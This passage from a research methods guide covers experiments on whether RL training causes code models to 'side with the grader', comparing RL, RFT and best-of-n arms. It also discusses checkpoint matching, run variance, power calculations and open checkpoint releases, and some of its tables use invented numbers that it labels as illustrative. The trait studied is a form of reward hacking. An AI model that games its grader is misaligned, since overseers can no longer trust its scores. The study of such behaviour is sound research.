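Suppose first that RFT also reaches 48% and passes as many tasks as RL. Imitating successful outputs is then enough to produce the trait, so the trait doesn't require learning from failures or GRPO's weighting of prompts. The reward may still have caused it, because the checker determines which outputs RFT trains on. The next experiments would be to train on unfiltered outputs from the base model and to change what the checker accepts. Replacing RL with RFT would not be a promising way to prevent the trait.

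Suppose instead that best-of-16 reaches 48% and RFT stays at 30%. About 49% of the base model's working programs must then already side with the grader, compared with about 3% of its failing ones. The simplest explanation is that RL made working programs common and the trait became common as a result, which the team could have predicted before training. RFT's lower rate would also fit, because selection alone would produce a rate of about 35% at a 70% pass rate.

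Matching averages could still be a coincidence. If selection explains the match, RL and best-of-16 should agree with the grader on largely the same tasks, which the team can check without further training.

### Comparing whole trajectories

Comparing only the final models can't show whether one arm has just gone further through the same changes as another. The team should therefore save checkpoints from every trained arm and then decide which ones to compare.

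| Compute used (invented numbers) | RL: passed | RL: KL from base | RL: sides with grader | RFT: passed | RFT: KL from base | RFT: sides with grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45% | 2 nats | 18% | 35% | 2 nats | 16% |
| 50% | 70% | 6 nats | 26% | 50% | 4 nats | 21% |
| 75% | 88% | 14 nats | 37% | 61% | 6 nats | 26% |
| 100% | 97% | 25 nats | 48% | 70% | 9 nats | 30% |

At equal compute, the RL model sides with the grader more often than the RFT model, 48% of the time compared with 30% at the end of training. When both models pass 70% of the tasks, the RFT model does so more often, 30% compared with 26%. At a KL divergence of 6 nats, both do so 26% of the time. Which method produces more of the trait therefore depends on whether the models are matched on compute, pass rate or KL divergence.

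The team can also get a trajectory for best-of-n by varying *n*. With five or six samples, it passes about 70% of the tasks, and the selected programs follow the grader about 18% of the time. The team can't match best-of-n to the trained arms by KL divergence here, because at a base pass rate of 20% its divergence can't exceed 1.6 nats, and the first saved checkpoints are already at 2.

The choice of alignment has changed a finding in real experiments. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied how much models forget when they learn a new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings each for SFT and GRPO, and then tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks. Among models with equal accuracy on the new task, those trained with RL had forgotten much less.

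When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL divergence on the new task, most of the difference between the methods disappeared. A single curve explained 96% of the variance in forgetting for a small image classifier and 71% for the language models. In the classifier, they could also calculate which correct labels lay closest to the original model's outputs. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

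Both comparisons are valid. RL reached a given accuracy with less KL divergence, and models with equal KL divergence forgot roughly the same amount. But KL divergence doesn't always predict forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports an experiment in which the RL model had a higher KL divergence than the SFT model but kept more of its earlier ability.

For a causal question, it is best to match checkpoints mainly on compute, because the team sets it before training. Reward and KL divergence are results of training, so matching on them can remove part of the effect under study. Matching on reward is still useful for the narrower question of whether a method produces more of the trait than expected from its success rate.

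### Runs, tasks and checkpoints

The team can resample the 400 test tasks to estimate how much a model's score depends on the choice of tasks, but this doesn't show how much the result would change if they trained the model again. With one training run per arm and 10,000 tasks, the 95% interval for the 18-point difference would be only about ±1.3 points, even if the result of a second run might differ by 10 points. Rerunning the evaluation of a finished model doesn't measure the variation between training runs either. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that read images, reports a standard deviation below half a point on each of five tasks when one model was evaluated three times. It warns that such repeats leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test items.

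Recent estimates of these sources of noise vary widely:

- Evaluation alone can be very noisy on small tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in single-attempt accuracy.
- *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three nearly identical RL runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent. Their average scores spread over 1.6 points on benchmarks close to the training tasks and 2.0 points on others.
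- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that retraining with a new seed moved results about twice as much as the usual error bar for test sampling would suggest.
- Chaudhry's three GRPO runs on easy prompts scored 70.0%, 75.3% and 77.7%, while the three on mixed prompts were within a point of one another.

Three runs are too few to estimate the spread well. The standard deviation on Chaudhry's mixed prompts was 0.5 points, but if scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends to about 3 points.

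Dispositions may vary more between runs than accuracy does. *Why2Speak* (2026) measures how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its reasoning after RL with either of two rewards. With a reward for accuracy, the effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in three runs. Each effect was statistically significant within its run, so someone with only one run could have confidently reported either sign. With a reward for faithful reasoning, the effects were +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The difference between the two rewards was smaller than the variation between runs.

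Verma gives a standard formula for the number of runs each arm needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, when the standard deviation between runs is σ, the number is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

In Verma's experiments, σ was about 5 points. With that σ, detecting a 9-point difference takes five runs per arm, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 98. If σ were 10 points, detecting the 9-point difference would take 20. The formula gives two runs per arm for the 18-point difference between RL and RFT, but two runs are too few to estimate σ well. The base model and best-of-16 need no repeated runs because they involve no new training.

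Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. The team gives the two runs in each pair, one from each arm, the same initial adapter weights and prompt order, then analyses the difference within each pair. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports three such pairs for GRPO and a variant of it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The variant led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. Ignoring the pairing gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.0 to 3.4 points for the average lead, and using it gives 1.8 to 2.6. Pairing may help less when the arms differ as much as RL and RFT do, because their training soon diverges.

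In the worked example, suppose five pairs of runs give RL leads of 14, 22, 17, 21 and 16 points. The average is 18, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 22. All arms should also answer the same test tasks, so that an unusually easy set doesn't favour one of them.

Checkpoints from the same run are repeated measures of that run and do not count as separate runs. If random variation between runs gives a run's four checkpoints a correlation of 0.8 with each other, averaging them gives about as much information as 1.2 independent runs. A simple solution is to fit one slope per run for how fast the rate of siding with the grader rises, and then compare the five RL slopes with the five RFT slopes.

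### Keeping the comparison fair

Choosing the best result from many settings favours the arm with the most settings. If nine settings are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best one will score on average about 7 points above the mean by luck. The team should therefore try the same number of settings in each trained arm, choose by pass rate on separate tasks, and rerun the chosen setting with new seeds. It should not choose by the rate of siding with the grader, since that is the outcome being measured.

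Changing the limit on output length can reverse a comparison between an RL model and its base model. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports 18 GRPO runs, three seeds for each of six conditions. The researchers generated answers of up to 65,536 tokens, then calculated what the score would have been at lower limits, counting unfinished answers as wrong. In all 18 runs, the RL model scored higher than its base model at low limits and lower at high ones. This held for both the final checkpoint and the one with the best validation score.

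When the study measures a disposition, counting an unfinished answer as not siding with the grader would be arbitrary. Suppose 10% of the RL model's answers and 3% of the RFT model's reach the limit before the style is clear. RL's lead could then be anywhere from 15 to 28 points, depending on how those answers would have ended. The team should report that range, or raise the limit until few answers reach it.

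Before training, the team should write down the main comparison, the alignment, the checkpoint it will use and how it will treat unfinished answers, as Chaudhry did for the main hypotheses. It should also define what would count as a match, because a difference that isn't statistically significant does not show that RFT matches RL. With a standard deviation of 5 points and five unpaired runs per arm, the interval around an observed difference of zero is about ±7 points. Showing that the two arms are within 5 points of each other would take at least nine runs per arm.

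### What to run first

The arms need very different amounts of compute. The table uses the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model whose RL run generates and trains on 614 million tokens. It assumes that test answers are also 4,000 tokens long.

| Arm | Compute per run, with the RL run as 1 |
|---|---|
| Scoring stored outputs again, with other rules for format and length | Almost 0 |
| Best-of-16 from the base model on 400 tasks | 0.01 |
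| One-round RFT, with one pass over the successes | 0.4 |
| RL with a format-only or random reward | Up to 1 |
| Matched RFT, or continued pretraining at matched compute | 1 |
| RL on the same tasks with another reward | About 1 |
| The same recipe on another base model | About 1 for a similar size, plus new baselines |

Tuning can use up nearly all the compute that RFT saves over GRPO. On Chaudhry's mixed prompts, the three final RFT runs took 7.0 GPU-hours to train and the three GRPO runs took 27.1. But the search for good RFT settings took another 22.1 hours. Including evaluation, the totals were 31.0 hours for RFT and 32.0 for GRPO. Those totals leave out the shared sampling that supplied the RFT data.

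A team with little compute should first rescore its stored outputs, then run best-of-16. If best-of-16 matches RL in both pass rate and siding with the grader, the arms that need more compute become much less urgent. If it falls well short, as in the worked example, one-round RFT is the natural next step. After that, repeating the RL and RFT runs with new seeds is probably more useful than adding another arm. Continued pretraining can wait if the RL run is small, because so little extra text is unlikely to change the model much.

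### Models with released checkpoints

Researchers who can't afford an RL run can study a released one if the developer also released the starting model. The Olmo 3 family, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), offers the widest choice. Ettinger and colleagues describe the release as including every stage and checkpoint. The model card for Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* lists separate base, SFT, preference-tuned and final RL models at 7 and 32 billion parameters. But according to the card, a checkpointing problem left only the last few RL checkpoints of that model, and the card refers users to other runs for a fuller series. According to a copy of the Olmo 3 7B Think card on the website of the hosting company FriendliAI, that model's post-training checkpoints are available by step number.

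The estimated effect of RL depends on which starting model the final one is compared with. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, Ai2's card lists scores for the 32-billion-parameter model of 42.2 after SFT, 69.7 after preference tuning and 59.8 after RL. A reader who compared the final model only with the SFT model would credit RL with a 17.6-point gain, although the score fell by 9.9 points during RL.

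Ai2 trained *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math* with RL directly from a base model, and trained related models on code, instruction following and mixed tasks. The training data are public. The model card mentions only the final checkpoint and the base model, so the release may not support a study of the whole training trajectory. The card also lists the mathematics dataset as the training data in one place and the coding dataset in another, a conflict that needs resolving before building a matched RFT arm.

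The most complete grid is pre-to-post-olmo's *Math-Models*, a set of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models whose design closely resembles the mathematics experiment by Shen and colleagues. It covers 15 amounts of pretraining, from 10.5 to 200 billion tokens. For each, it provides the pretrained model, a version with the learning rate lowered, the SFT model and a GRPO checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 3,000. The 450 RL checkpoints are small enough to test with little compute. The files contain weights but no optimiser state, so researchers can't resume the RL runs exactly. Each amount of pretraining has only one RL run, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

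*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger open model, with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active for each token. Its developers released checkpoints from pretraining, midtraining, SFT, preference tuning and RL, but the report does not mention a series of checkpoints from within the RL run. The release is therefore better suited to comparing the RL model with its starting model than to following a trait during RL.
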